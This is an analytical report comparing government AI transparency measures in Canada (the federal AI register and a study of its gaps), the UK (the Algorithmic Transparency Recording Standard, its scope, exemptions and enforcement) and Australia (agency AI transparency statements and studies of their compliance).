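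The entry does not give the source of the "multiple different datasets" that the tool indexes, scores and ranks. The field for personal information banks is more useful. It lists 28 of them, more than for any other system in the register, and a reader can look up each one to see what kinds of records it holds. The tool produces ranked matches and security flags.

The entry has almost no information on what happens after a flag. Das and colleagues point out that a flag might be advice to the officer or might automatically lead to a search. No field gives an error rate or specifies how close a match has to be. A traveller who is often stopped because of a common name could learn from the entry that such software exists, but not how to get a false match corrected.

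### The "Bureaucratic Silences" study

Das and three colleagues at the University of Toronto analysed all 409 entries using ADMAPS (algorithmic decision-making adapted for the public sector), a framework with three parts: the algorithm, bureaucratic process and human discretion. The first covers the algorithm's data, the kind of help it gives and how uncertain its results are. The second includes resources, training and law, and the third includes expertise, value judgments and rules of thumb. One author did the initial coding, and the group then discussed it and settled disagreements. They did not calculate how often independent coders would have agreed, so their interpretations are less reliable than their counts.

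| Feature | Share of the 409 systems |
|---|---|
| Designed for government employees | 86.3% |
| In development | 44% |
| In production | 39% |
| Developed in-house | 43.3% |
| Developed by outside vendors | 38.1% |
| Open source | 6.1% |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% |
| Data practices not specified | 24.4% |

Das and colleagues describe these systems as internal tools for efficiency, but the 86.3% figure measures who operates the systems, not whom they affect. Border officers and benefits staff are government employees, and the software they use can affect travellers and claimants. The register has no field for the people a system affects, so nobody can use it to calculate the more important figure, the share of systems that affect the public.

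Microsoft is the largest vendor, with 46 systems. Das and colleagues argue that this dependence on foreign companies undermines Canada's talk of "sovereign AI". Lowey (2026) reports in *Ottawa is using AI mainly for governance and security* that Trevor Potts of the group Evidence for Democracy has similar worries about American vendors and Canadians' personal data.

The study sorts the systems into four types by purpose but does not give a count for each type. A large share are informational tools, which search, summarise or draft. One of these is CANChat, a government chatbot that several departments have adopted or adapted. Predictive systems estimate a risk or an outcome, such as the chance that a low-value parcel is a problem. Systems classed as prescriptive steer officials towards a particular response, for example by highlighting "essential details" in an employer's application to hire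 a foreign worker. The last type automates office tasks such as turning scanned permits into structured data.

Das and colleagues found that the entries deal with uncertainty in three ways. Many describe a system as a pilot or an experiment. Others emphasise accuracy and reliability, even for tasks where mistakes are likely. For instance, the entry for a tool that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers suggests near-instant reliability "when certain criteria are met", although poor images and new kinds of fraud could cause errors. A third group does not mention limits or errors.

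Researchers call the information missing from the register "bureaucratic silences". Entries rarely explain how staff learn to use a system, how they recognise its mistakes or when they can overrule it. Many describe faster work but do not explain the new procedures for checking the output. The register also has little information on how privacy law applies when a vendor runs the software.

### Whether the register shapes accountability

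Das and colleagues believe these gaps affect accountability as well as leaving readers short of information. They call the register an instrument of "ontological design", meaning that it helps determine what counts as government AI and therefore what officials have to answer for. They think the entries present AI as reliable equipment operated by a responsible human, so that if a system leads an officer to a bad decision, people blame the officer and overlook the system's design.

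Their main example is Chinook, software that IRCC, the immigration department, uses to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Lawyers and researchers have criticised it for years, but the register has no entry under that name, though the authors acknowledge that it could be listed under another. IRCC has maintained that Chinook is a spreadsheet-based tool that contains no AI, which would explain its absence. That explanation partly supports the authors' argument, since a spreadsheet can influence how an officer reads an application whether or not anyone classifies it as AI.

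Ministers already treat the register as an answer to questions about accountability. A June 2026 briefing note suggested that the president of the Treasury Board cite it as the way the government provides transparency. The minister responsible for AI told a parliamentary committee about its "hundreds of government uses of AI", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. A member of Parliament could easily use the register to prepare questions about vendors and personal data, but would have to learn about Chinook elsewhere.

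Still, the stronger version of the argument goes beyond the evidence. Critics did not need a register entry to scrutinise Chinook. The directive on automated decisions and the Federal Court's power to review a refusal both apply whether or not a system is in the register. The study analyses the wording of entries and shows that the register makes some questions much easier to ask than others, but it offers no case in which an official avoided responsibility because a system was missing.

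The register's origins also explain some of its gaps. The government called it a minimum viable product, meaning a basic version for collecting feedback, and staff could include only what their existing sources contained. Details about training may therefore be missing more because those sources lacked them than because anyone judged them unimportant.

The government does not appear to have replied to the study. When the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat launched the register, it said it wanted to inform the public and build trust, and also to help departments plan and avoid building the same thing twice. The current fields suit the aim of helping departments fairly well. A department that wants a legal research tool, for example, can find out that Justice Canada has been evaluating several. The fields are much less useful to someone whose application was rejected with the help of an AI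 system.

### Register entries and published AIAs

Some systems, such as the model that helps manage the employment insurance workload, have both a register entry and an AIA. According to its register entry, this model identifies cases where "a recalculation will not result in any change". The two documents complement each other, but the register has no field linking an entry to its AIA. Scassa recommends adding such links and, when a department cannot publish an assessment, at least recording whether it has done one.

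Many systems in the register have no AIA, often for good reason. A general chatbot such as CANChat does not normally make or support administrative decisions. Systems still in development may not have reached the point when a department must publish an AIA. The directive also leaves out most systems from before April 2020, while the register includes AI dating back to 1994.

A system can also need an AIA without clearly belonging in the register, because the directive covers simple automation as well as AI. IRCC's tools for sorting work permit applications have a published AIA, although staff wrote all the tools' rules by hand. The AI strategy covers only technology that can adapt after its initial training. A Canadian scheme like Robodebt would therefore have had no obvious place in the register, even if it had needed an AIA.

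Systems that seem to belong in both are more worrying. The tool that highlights details in employers' applications helps officers reach decisions, and so does a border agency system that flags "pre-determined areas of concern" in security screening. Based on those descriptions, each would need a published AIA before launch unless it was exempt because of its age or for another reason. Das and colleagues noticed that few register entries showed a completed AIA but did not publish a list matching systems to assessments.

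An older independent database gives a rough idea of the gap. Researchers at Western University in Ontario found 303 automated tools in government, and Das and colleagues cite their finding that only 4%, or about 12, had a public government assessment. In 2024 The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 published AIAs in total. Neither figure shows how many departments broke the rules, because Government of Canada guidance confirms that much federal AI falls outside the directive. Measuring compliance would require the register to record whether the directive applies to each system and, if not, why. Departments have to work this out anyway, so the extra column would add little work.

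### The second version

The Government of Canada (2025) marked updates to the first version as "not planned", and there is no sign that it has added or changed entries since the launch. It is preparing a second version to replace the first. It says it collected comments through an online form from January to March 2026, and it promised to publish a summary in the autumn. In June, it reported that it was drafting the second version on schedule, for publication by the end of the year. Neither the summary nor the new register appears to have come out by early December.

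The replacement is supposed to fill several of the gaps that Das and colleagues found. The government has promised information on how developers trained each model, how departments check its quality and measure its success, and what they do about bias, privacy and security. It also expects institutions to update their entries regularly, but it has not set a public timetable or a penalty for missing updates.

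Regular updates to the register will matter more as spending on AI grows. Pringle (2026) reports in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that the federal government plans to spend C$1 billion on adopting AI across its departments and services. Even without new projects, the existing entries are going out of date. In November 2025 the register listed 44% of its systems as in development, and a reader a year later cannot tell which of those are now in use.

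## The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The UK government discloses its use of AI mainly through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template on which a public body describes one algorithmic tool at a time. Anyone can search the records on GOV.UK. A record is about as detailed as a published Canadian AIA, but it doesn't produce a score or trigger any safeguards. Central government departments have had to publish records since 2024, under an administrative rule.

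### How a voluntary standard became mandatory

The standard grew out of a stricter proposal from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. After reviewing bias in algorithmic decisions, the Centre recommended a mandatory transparency duty for every public sector organisation that used algorithms in significant decisions about individuals. To advance this recommendation, it supported the officials drafting a standard and commissioned a study of public attitudes, BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*.

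The researchers spent more than five hours over three weeks discussing algorithms in policing, parking and recruitment with 36 members of the public. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021), a blog post from the same advisory body under its later name, reports that most participants knew little about the subject and rarely thought about it. In the last session, participants helped revise prototypes of the disclosure. The template suits such an audience because it has two tiers, a few sentences for the general public and a long technical section for specialists.

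The government launched the ATRS in November 2021, after promising action on algorithmic transparency in its national plan for the Open Government Partnership. The standard was voluntary, and few organisations adopted it. After the government published a White Paper on AI regulation in March 2023, a member of the House of Lords asked about the case for a statutory duty. The government replied that the standard was still evolving, according to the website Parallel Parliament.

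On 6 February 2024 the government announced that it would make the ATRS mandatory for central departments and intended to extend the requirement to the rest of the public sector over time. The next month it opened a larger online repository and revised the template. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) explains that the revision separated information about models from information about datasets, which made it easier to describe an off-the-shelf model that several departments use for different jobs.

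Departments started work in March 2024 without final rules on which tools counted or what they could withhold. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set those rules on 17 December. The government also released a batch of records that month, including one for the routing software that replaced the Home Office's visa-streaming tool. The software's risk profiles are still secret, so a record can confirm that a tool exists without giving applicants the rules that matter most to them.

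### Who must publish, and the position in Scotland

The mandate covers all ministerial and non-ministerial departments. It also covers arm's-length bodies (executive agencies and other public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) if they provide public or frontline services or routinely deal with the public. HM Land Registry and the prison and probation service are in scope, but the National Infrastructure Commission, which advises on long-term projects, probably isn't. Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, including the intelligence agencies, are exempt.

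The first phase of the rollout covered 16 ministerial departments and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. The second phase covers the remaining departments and the arm's-length bodies. The minister Clark (2025) confirmed in *Public Sector* that the ATRS is only a recommendation for everyone else. Councils therefore don't have to publish a record when they use an algorithm to help decide who gets housing, although several councils have published records voluntarily.

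Scotland has its own AI register. The Government Digital Service, which runs the ATRS, says that its transparency programme does not cover the whole UK and that the devolved governments decide how it applies in their areas. The ATRS policy does not require Scottish public bodies to use the Scottish register, so any such requirement would have to come from Scotland. In mid-2026, the list of publishers in the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* included the Welsh Government and Social Care Wales but no Scottish body, though the list omits some agencies that have published records. People in Scotland can still use the ATRS to look up tools that UK departments run there, such as HMRC's.

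### Which tools need a record

An algorithmic tool, under the policy, is a product, application or device that uses "complex algorithms" to solve or help solve a specific problem. It needs a record if it meets either of two tests:

- It has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect.
- It interacts directly with the general public.

A tool that only sorts or scores cases can still have significant influence if it meaningfully assists the decision-making process. "Public effect" means an impact on people or groups anywhere in the world, whatever their nationality. It includes legal and economic effects, as well as effects on rights and on eligibility for a programme. The policy focuses on operational decisions about particular people or organisations, so it normally excludes the models that analysts use to plan policy.

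The same technology can fall on either side of the line, as these examples from the policy show.

| Technology | Needs a record | Does not need a record |
|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Digitising paper application forms for a public service | Digitising handwritten documents for an archive |
| Chatbot | Answering the public's questions on a government website | Answering staff questions about internal IT |
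| Large language model | Summarising what the public submits to a consultation | Summarising internal meetings with Microsoft Copilot |
| Facial recognition | Checking a passport applicant against a photo on file | Unlocking a work phone |
| Statistical model | Choosing patients for the COVID-19 shielding list | Estimating total demand for a service |

Software that reads application forms is in scope because it may misread some people's handwriting and so harm their chances. The examples do not cover an official who pastes a claimant's letter into Copilot for a summary. This use is occasional and internal, like the meeting notes, but the summary could affect a decision about one person.

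The UK policy covers chatbots that only direct people to web pages, which Canada's directive leaves out. It also deals more directly with the kind of triage tool that Canada's immigration department considers exempt. A UK tool that measures a case's complexity and assigns a caseworker accordingly needs a record if the way it does this could affect the decision.

The reference to complex algorithms could have excluded a system like Robodebt, which relied on simple arithmetic, but departments seem to interpret it broadly. The UK government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, the search page for the repository, includes mortgage calculators and a tool that calculates care providers' fees from fixed rules. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for people writing records, also advises that a tool's use usually matters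 more than its complexity.

### What a department can withhold

The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act, under which people can request documents from public bodies. Under the policy, officials should imagine that they have written a full internal record and that somebody has requested it. If they would release all of it, they should publish all of it. If they would black out some parts, they should remove those parts or make them less specific. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they should publish nothing. The government expects this last case to be rare.

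The usual grounds for withholding details are:

- national security
- the risk that people will learn to cheat the tool
- a supplier's intellectual property
- commercially sensitive information.

Officials should normally try giving less detail before leaving a field blank. For example, they might name the type of data but not each source. If they withhold a whole field, the policy recommends that they mark it "EXEMPT" and add a general reason.

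Some grounds for refusing an information request don't apply to transparency records. A department can't cite the cost of answering, because it has to write only one record per tool. It shouldn't need the exemption for personal data either, since a record describes the tool and not the people whose data it processes. The policy also warns against using commercial secrecy too freely. It says companies that want to sell software for decisions about the public "should be comfortable with this level of transparency", and departments should tell bidders so in the invitation to tender. In *Public Sector* (Murray, 2025), a minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) went further, telling Parliament that suppliers must provide enough information for a record.

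Each department applies these exemptions to its own tools. The ATRS policy provides no appeal, so a reader who doubts a redaction is more likely to get the missing text through a freedom of information request than through a complaint under the ATRS.

### From identifying a tool to retiring its record

Every department under the mandate names a single point of contact, who identifies the tools in scope and makes sure each one has a record. A lead for each record then collects information from data scientists, any supplier and the people who use the tool. The guidance recommends starting the record while the tool is still being designed, when the people who know the answers are easier to find.

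The lead first completes tier 1, which gives the tool's name, a short description, a web address and a contact email. A reader with only a basic idea of what an algorithm is should be able to understand this tier. In the guidance's example, an imaginary council assigns secondary school places by computer. Its tier 1 text explains that popular schools have published admissions criteria, that applying them by hand is slow and sometimes leads to errors, and that the tool now applies them automatically.

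Tier 2 is for journalists, campaigners and other public bodies. It covers who owns the tool, why they introduced it, how it fits into a decision, how the model works, what data it uses, and what risks the department has found. Once the lead has the information, writing it up usually takes three to five hours.

Clearance may take longer. Senior managers and the legal, data ethics and communications teams may all need to approve the record. They check for details that would help fraudsters or hackers, although, according to the guidance, secrecy is a weak defence against cyberattacks. If the contents of a record make a tool vulnerable, the tool probably has faults that need fixing anyway. The communications team also prepares for press questions.

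The lead then sends the record to the ATRS team at the Government Digital Service, which uploads it. A department must publish records for tools in pilot or full use, but the policy sets no deadline in days or weeks. Canada's directive is stricter on timing, because a department has to release its AIA before launch. When a UK department retires a tool that has a record, it must submit an updated record that marks the tool as "Retired".

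The template has changed several times. Version 4, from May 2025, separates the data used to develop a model from the data it processes in daily use. According to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), this version also suits ready-made products and large language models better, since a department that buys such a model may know little about its training data.

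### The February 2025 change to spending controls

UK departments need central approval for digital spending above certain thresholds. In February 2025 the government added the ATRS to the commitments departments must meet under these controls. PublicTechnology reported that the new text requires buyers to publish a record for any algorithmic tool "involved in decision making with public impact".

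By June, officials reviewing spending proposals labelled as AI were checking them for compliance with the ATRS, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), the government's formal reply to several parliamentary reports. Under this check, a team that requests money for a tool in scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds (Murray, *Government Departments*, 2026).

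This lets the central unit withhold funding approval, a means of enforcement the ATRS had lacked. A team that needs several million pounds is likely to spend the five hours it takes to write a record, or at least promise to do so. But the check takes place when a team asks for money, often before the tool is finished, so the team can only promise a record. The Treasury's reply acknowledged part of this problem. Officials were still working out how to check that teams had kept their promises when assessing the finished digital service.

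Some tools will also avoid the check. A department that already owns its software may not need new money, and a small project may cost less than the threshold. A simple scoring tool may not be labelled as AI, the label that prompts the question. The controls also offer "earned autonomy", which may mean less central scrutiny, to departments that assess their own projects rigorously.

### A published record: the MOT risk rating

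Most cars in Great Britain need an annual roadworthiness inspection called an MOT test. Private garages carry out most tests. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) approves the garages and their testers, and visits them to check standards. DVSA's *MOT Risk Rating*, a record published on 10 February 2025, describes an algorithm that rates testers and garages red, amber or green to help examiners decide whom to visit first. Previously, DVSA decided the order by how long ago it had last visited.

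The record names the method, local outlier factor, which looks for testers whose behaviour is unusual. In its standard form, the algorithm places each tester at a point determined by their data and finds the *k* testers closest to that point. It then compares how crowded the neighbours' surroundings are with how crowded the tester's own are:

LOF(tester) = average density around the *k* neighbours ÷ density around the tester

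A score near 1 means the tester is surrounded by similar testers. If a tester is three units from their nearest neighbours, and those neighbours are typically one unit from the testers around them, the density around the tester is about a third of theirs and the score is about 3. DVSA converts the scores into colours, but the record doesn't give the cut-off points.

An unusual tester may still be doing the job properly. Someone who mostly tests old vans, for example, might correctly fail far more vehicles than average. The method can also miss bad practice if it is common enough. With *k* set at 50, a group of 200 testers who all took the same shortcut could appear normal. DVSA lists values of *k* from 50 to 5,000 that it used in tuning the model, but doesn't say which one it chose or why.

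DVSA condensed 10 million data items, presumably individual tests, into 64,000 samples with eight attributes each. There are about 64,000 active testers, so each sample probably represents one tester. The testers enter the original data themselves when they complete a test. The record describes the attributes only as "various features relating to tester behaviour". They could include failure rates, the time each test takes or the hour of day, but a tester can't find out which. The record also doesn't explain how DVSA turns data on individual testers into ratings for 23,000 garages.

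**Performance.** The entry for model performance is "N/A", even though the tool is in full use and about 150 officers use it daily. Elsewhere in the record, DVSA says it is reviewing the tool's accuracy and effectiveness. It could measure this fairly easily, because every visit produces a result, by comparing how often examiners find serious problems at red and green garages. Rates of 30% at red garages and 10% at green ones, for example, would show that the ratings are useful. If the rates were the same, the ratings would be no better for choosing visits than DVSA's earlier practice of going to the garages that had waited longest.

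The DVSA record is most informative about human review. Examiners see the rating alongside other information, such as the date of the last visit, and choose their visits themselves. DVSA bases disciplinary decisions only on other evidence, such as what an examiner finds at the garage. It also recognises that a red rating could influence how an examiner sees a garage before arriving. Inspectors had the same concern about the Home Office's visa tool. To address this, DVSA shows examiners more information and trains them, but the record includes no test of whether that works.

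The field for appeals describes how examiners can report a rating they think is wrong. It gives no appeal route for testers, who don't see their ratings because DVSA keeps them internal to prevent misuse. The entry for an impact assessment is "N/A".

None of this is alarming for a tool that only decides the order of garage visits. But the same template applies to tools that score benefit claimants, and this case shows that a department can publish a record without any accuracy figures. The Government Digital Service even included this record among its examples when it presented its progress in May 2025.

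DVSA acquired the tool as a small part of a larger contract with the software company Kainos. A reviewer checking the spending on such a contract would need to know that it included the algorithm.

### How many records departments have published

The repository held seven records in March 2024, according to National Audit Office figures reported by Computer Weekly. Only eight of 32 organisations told the office, which is the public spending watchdog, that they always or usually complied with the standard, which was just becoming mandatory. By January 2025 the repository held 33 records, according to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the Committee of Public Accounts, a group of members of Parliament that examines public spending.

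In May 2025 the Government Digital Service reported 59 records, 53 of them added over the previous year. Over "the last few months" it had published 26 from central departments and their arm's-length bodies, and 10 from devolved administrations and local government. By July the total was above 70. In April 2026 *Designing transparency for government AI* reported a total of 125.

The highest count so far is 136 records from 73 public bodies, in Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an independent project that copied every record into one dataset. The page is undated but probably later than the April figure. DSIT and the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs much of the benefits system, had the most records, six each. The Home Office is not among the top six publishers, so it had at most five.

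In November 2025 Murray told Parliament that departments had published "over 36" records, although another minister had said over 70 in July. The May batch contained 36 records (26 central and 10 other), so someone may have mistaken it for the total.

In June 2025, the government set a target of publishing records by the end of the year for all the in-scope tools that departments had identified by March 2025. The Government Digital Service reports that it met this target in December, and describes the result as "a full picture of how data and algorithms are used" in central government services. This is an exaggeration, because the target left out tools that departments introduced or discovered after March, as well as arm's-length bodies, which include the agencies that run prisons and supervise MOT testing.

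Nobody outside government can calculate what share of the required records exists. In his February 2026 answer, Murray acknowledged that no single mandatory reporting system counts every AI tool in use. Asked eleven days earlier whether the government had a register of its AI systems, he had pointed to the ATRS (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*), which lists only the tools that departments have identified and written up.

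The total also includes records that the mandate doesn't require, such as those from councils and those for internal tools like a chatbot that answers HMRC staff's questions about security policies. Other records describe tools with serious consequences, including risk assessments for people on probation and fraud checks on advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. A rise from 125 to 136 could therefore mean 11 more tools of either kind.

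### The March 2026 evaluation of public trust

The ATRS is supposed to increase public trust, and the Government Digital Service planned to find out whether it does. In its June 2025 reply, the Treasury promised that evaluations would begin that summer and that the results would appear in the government's digital and AI roadmap.

The roadmap's website lists the evaluation as complete in March 2026 but describes it in only two sentences. According to these, the Government Digital Service "analysed published records" to determine how well they increased public understanding and trust, and gained insights for future transparency work. The description includes no sample size, measure of trust or findings. The UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026), which covers January to March, doesn't mention the evaluation.

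If the method was limited to analysing records, it couldn't have answered the question. Researchers can judge whether records are clear and complete by reading them, but to measure trust they have to ask people. They could show a record to one group of benefit claimants and not to another, then ask both groups how much they trust the tool. The choice of records would also matter, because some could serve their purpose by lowering trust. A reader might reasonably trust the MOT tool less, for example, after learning that DVSA has published no performance figures for it.

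DSIT also worked with CEIMIA, an AI research centre in Montreal, to review the standard and collect comments from international experts. In April 2026, the government was still considering the resulting recommendations for a future update.

### Missing records and the lack of penalties

The Committee of Public Accounts argued in March 2025 that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. It found that too few departments were reporting their tools and seriously doubted whether DSIT had enough leverage over the rest of government. Computer Weekly also reported criticism that few bodies had used the standard even though the government had hundreds of AI-related contracts.

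DSIT's officials agreed with the committee that there should be more records. They told it that publication was speeding up and that they wanted to strengthen the "stick" of central controls. Publication did speed up, and the number of records almost quadrupled between January 2025 and April 2026. The committee also asked for a letter within six months on departments' compliance. The government agreed to this but gave itself until January 2026.

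Murray, speaking for the government, described the ATRS as "a policy mandate rather than a legislative requirement" and relied on the spending controls for enforcement. The scope policy contains no fine, no public list of departments that have failed to publish and no complaints procedure. A department that buys no new software therefore faces little consequence for ignoring the rule beyond possible embarrassment.

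The government's earlier argument against a statutory duty, that the standard was still evolving, is weaker now that the template is on its fourth version and more than 70 bodies have used it. The template will probably change again, but Parliament could require departments to publish records and leave the template's contents to guidance. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's original proposal would also have applied to councils and police forces, which the mandate still doesn't cover.

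## Australia's AI transparency statements

An Australian AI transparency statement is a public page, typically about 500 words long, on which a federal agency explains why it uses AI, what kinds of work it uses AI for and how it controls the risks. The statement covers everything the agency does with AI, whereas a UK transparency record describes one tool. The agency doesn't have to name any of its systems.

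Agencies publish these statements under an administrative rule from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). Version 1.1 of the DTA's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2024. It gave agencies 90 days to appoint an accountable official responsible for carrying out the policy, and until 28 February 2025 to publish a statement. Version 2.0 replaced it on 15 December 2025, keeping both duties and adding several about individual uses of AI. Most of the new duties start on 15 December 2026.

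### Which agencies have to publish

The policy binds "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", federal bodies that are legally part of the Australian government. They include the departments, the tax office and Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. Corporate Commonwealth entities, which have a separate legal identity, are only encouraged to follow it.

Whether an organisation must publish a statement depends little on how much its decisions affect people. The National Disability Insurance Agency, which decides how much funding disabled people get for their support, doesn't have to publish one because it is a corporate entity, while the National Capital Authority, which looks after parts of Canberra, must do so.

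The policy doesn't apply to the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) names seven intelligence bodies that are wholly exempt, including the domestic security service and the foreign intelligence service. The Australian Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs and AUSTRAC, which monitors financial transactions for crime, are exempt only for their intelligence work, so they must publish statements about their other work. Exempt bodies can publish a statement voluntarily if it doesn't compromise national security, and the Department of Veterans' Affairs has done so.

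The policy also covers only AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* (2024) uses the OECD's definition, under which an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate an output. Robodebt made no such inferences, so an agency running the same scheme today could probably leave it out of its statement.

### What a statement must contain

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has rewritten the list of what transparency statements must contain since version 2.0 of the policy came out. The table compares the DTA's current *Standard for AI transparency statements* with the previous text. The current text mentions a central list of statements that opened in March 2026, so it probably dates from then or later.

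| Subject | Earlier Standard | Current Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Why the agency uses AI or is considering it | Why the agency does or doesn't use AI |
| Kind of use | Usage patterns and domains | Usage patterns and domains |
| Effect on the public | Uses where people may interact with AI, or where it may significantly affect them, without human review | Whether people may interact with AI directly; separately, whether it may significantly affect them; a brief overview of each |
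| Monitoring and protection | Measures to monitor AI and protect the public | How the agency monitors and maintains its AI; separately, safeguards for staff and the public |
| Policy | Overview of compliance with the policy | Overview of compliance with the policy |
| Other law | Compliance with legislation and regulation | No longer on the list |
| Contact | An email address for enquiries | Contact details for enquiries and for reporting AI safety concerns |

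Agencies must write the statement in plain language, show when it was last updated, and review it at least once a year or when something significant changes. They must also tell the DTA about each update.

Agencies describe their AI use by choosing from the seven usage patterns and six domains listed in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix D*. A tool that helps officials assess benefit claims, for example, would fit the pattern "decision-making and administrative action" and the domain "service delivery". The categories let a reader compare agencies, but they are coarse. The decision-making pattern covers both AI that refuses a claim by itself and AI that gives an official a recommendation, so a reader can't tell from the label which one an agency uses.

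The biggest improvement is in the items about the public. Under the earlier wording, an agency could leave out AI that significantly affected people as long as a human reviewed the output. That wording would not have covered the Home Office's visa-streaming tool, because an officer made every decision. The earlier item was also confusing, as *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) pointed out. It combined direct contact with AI, significant impact and the absence of human review, so an agency could deny the combination without revealing which part didn't apply.

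### The Treasury's statement and the DTA's

In its first AI transparency statement, Australia's Treasury, the economics department, claimed not to use AI in ways the public might "directly interact with or be significantly impacted by without human intervention". This could mean that AI had no effect on anyone outside the department, or that it affected people a great deal but an official looked at the output first.

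The wording has since improved. Ben Swift of the Australian National University (ANU) saves a copy of every agency's statement each day, and the history in APS AI Tracker's *Treasury* (2026) shows that the department rewrote the passage in an update dated 28 February 2026, exactly a year after the date on the original. The department now says that AI does not interact directly with the public or make decisions, and that humans oversee all uses of AI.

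Australia's AI transparency statements can leave unclear whether AI informs decisions that affect people. Treasury names its approved products, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, but mentions "low-risk use cases" without describing any. It gives workplace productivity as its usage pattern but lists no domain. It cites "robust processes, regular reviews and audits" as safeguards but doesn't say what was reviewed or found.

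The DTA's own statement is more specific. According to the copy in APS AI Tracker's *Digital Transformation Agency* (2026), it names the agency's two accountable officials and describes a particular use of AI, evaluating applications for Digital Marketplace Panel 2, a panel of technology suppliers to government. The software makes recommendations to a human decision maker. A supplier the agency turned down would know from the statement that AI may have played a part, and could ask how.

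The statement from the DTA, which writes the rules, also has faults. In one paragraph the agency says it will introduce the evaluation model in February 2026, but in another it lists the model among current uses. It left both in place when it last edited the page on 1 May. The statement assigns duties to the chief technology officer, whom the DTA had already replaced as an accountable official, and lists workplace productivity as a domain. The DTA argues that the AI could reduce human bias but gives no test results, and it still uses the old combined denial about effects on the public.

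### The February 2026 compliance study

Many agencies were late with their first statements. Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* reported that 55 met the deadline of 28 February 2025, which is about 60% of the 92 that the DTA later counted as bound by the requirement. The DTA admits that it failed to contact a small number of bodies in time, including two boards that set accounting and auditing standards. It contacted those two on 26 March, and they complied the next day.

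Weatherall and her colleagues at the government-funded ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society started looking for the statements in August 2025. They found no official list of the agencies that had to publish statements, or of the statements already online, so they took a list of 221 federal bodies from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner and matched 198 of them to websites.

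They first wrote code that ran repeated Google searches for statements on government websites, as a technically skilled member of the public might. It initially extracted the text of only 29 statements, and a refined version produced 110 links. They then searched each body's own website, both automatically and by hand. This yielded 101 links, and they considered it the more reliable method. The DTA recommended linking to the statement from the site's main menu, but very few bodies did so.

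The researchers published these first results in October 2025. In November the DTA sent them its list of 92 bodies, all of which it apparently considered compliant. The list included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which stopped operating in 2014. The researchers could find neither a website nor a statement for it. The mistake is small, but it suggests that nobody had checked the list against the bodies' web pages.

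After adding statements it had missed earlier, the team had 110, some of them voluntary. It found no statement for nearly half of the 208 bodies on its final list. The team then excluded bodies that were obviously exempt, such as courts and defence bodies, and those that another body's statement might cover. That left 30 bodies without a statement that were "potentially within the scope of the policy".

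The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) notes that the DTA considered all 30 bodies on the list out of scope. The DTA has a good case for many of them. The Reserve Bank, the National Gallery, the National Disability Insurance Agency and the Australian Renewable Energy Agency, for example, are all corporate entities. Weatherall and colleagues give the last of these as an example of a body that should be bound. The list supports widening the policy more than it shows that agencies ignored it.

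At least two of the 30 have published since. The Net Zero Economy Authority now appears among the bodies that must have a statement. The Safety, Rehabilitation and Compensation Commission, which oversees a workers' compensation scheme, has no staff of its own. In June 2026 it published a short page that refers readers to the statement of Comcare, the agency that supports it (SRCC, 2026).

One member of the team read all 110 statements and recorded whether each agency used AI, whom the public could contact and how the AI affected people.

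| Finding | Statements (of 110) |
|---|---|
| The agency says it doesn't use AI | 14 |
| A reader can't tell whether it uses AI | 5 |
| No mention of having appointed an accountable official | 11 |
| Mentions an official but gives no role or contact details | 7 |
| Repeats or paraphrases the Standard's wording on public impact | 19 |
| Doesn't address human oversight | 14 |

The online safety regulator, eSafety, was one of the five unclear cases because it wrote only that it "may employ AI" for various office functions. The Australian Federal Police wrote that it was "exploring opportunities to enrich data", which the researchers note could mean cleaning up an audio recording or predicting who will commit a crime. By contrast, IP Australia, the patent and trade mark office, disclosed a fully automated tool that checks trade marks and deals directly with the public.

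Some of these results depend on judgment, and no second reader checked the coding. The finding about accountable officials is also debatable. According to Mallesons' *AI transparency in government leaderboard*, the Standard does not explicitly require agencies to identify the official, although an agency reporting on its compliance with the policy would almost have to say whether it has one. The finding of 19 copied answers is harder to dispute, because anyone can compare them with the Standard. Weatherall and colleagues blame the copying more on the Standard's drafting than on the agencies.

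A second study, *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026), found 101 statements among 173 eligible bodies in November 2025, or 58%. The DTA's figure was 100%. The figures differ because the DTA recognises far fewer bodies as bound by the requirement, and the study's list presumably includes many that the DTA would class as corporate or as part of a larger agency.

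Pan and colleagues found monitoring measures in over 92% of statements, while Weatherall and colleagues thought very few set out a process for monitoring or evaluation. These findings can both be right because Pan's team counted any sentence about how an agency oversees its AI, even a promise of "regular reviews" with no detail on what the agency measures or how often.

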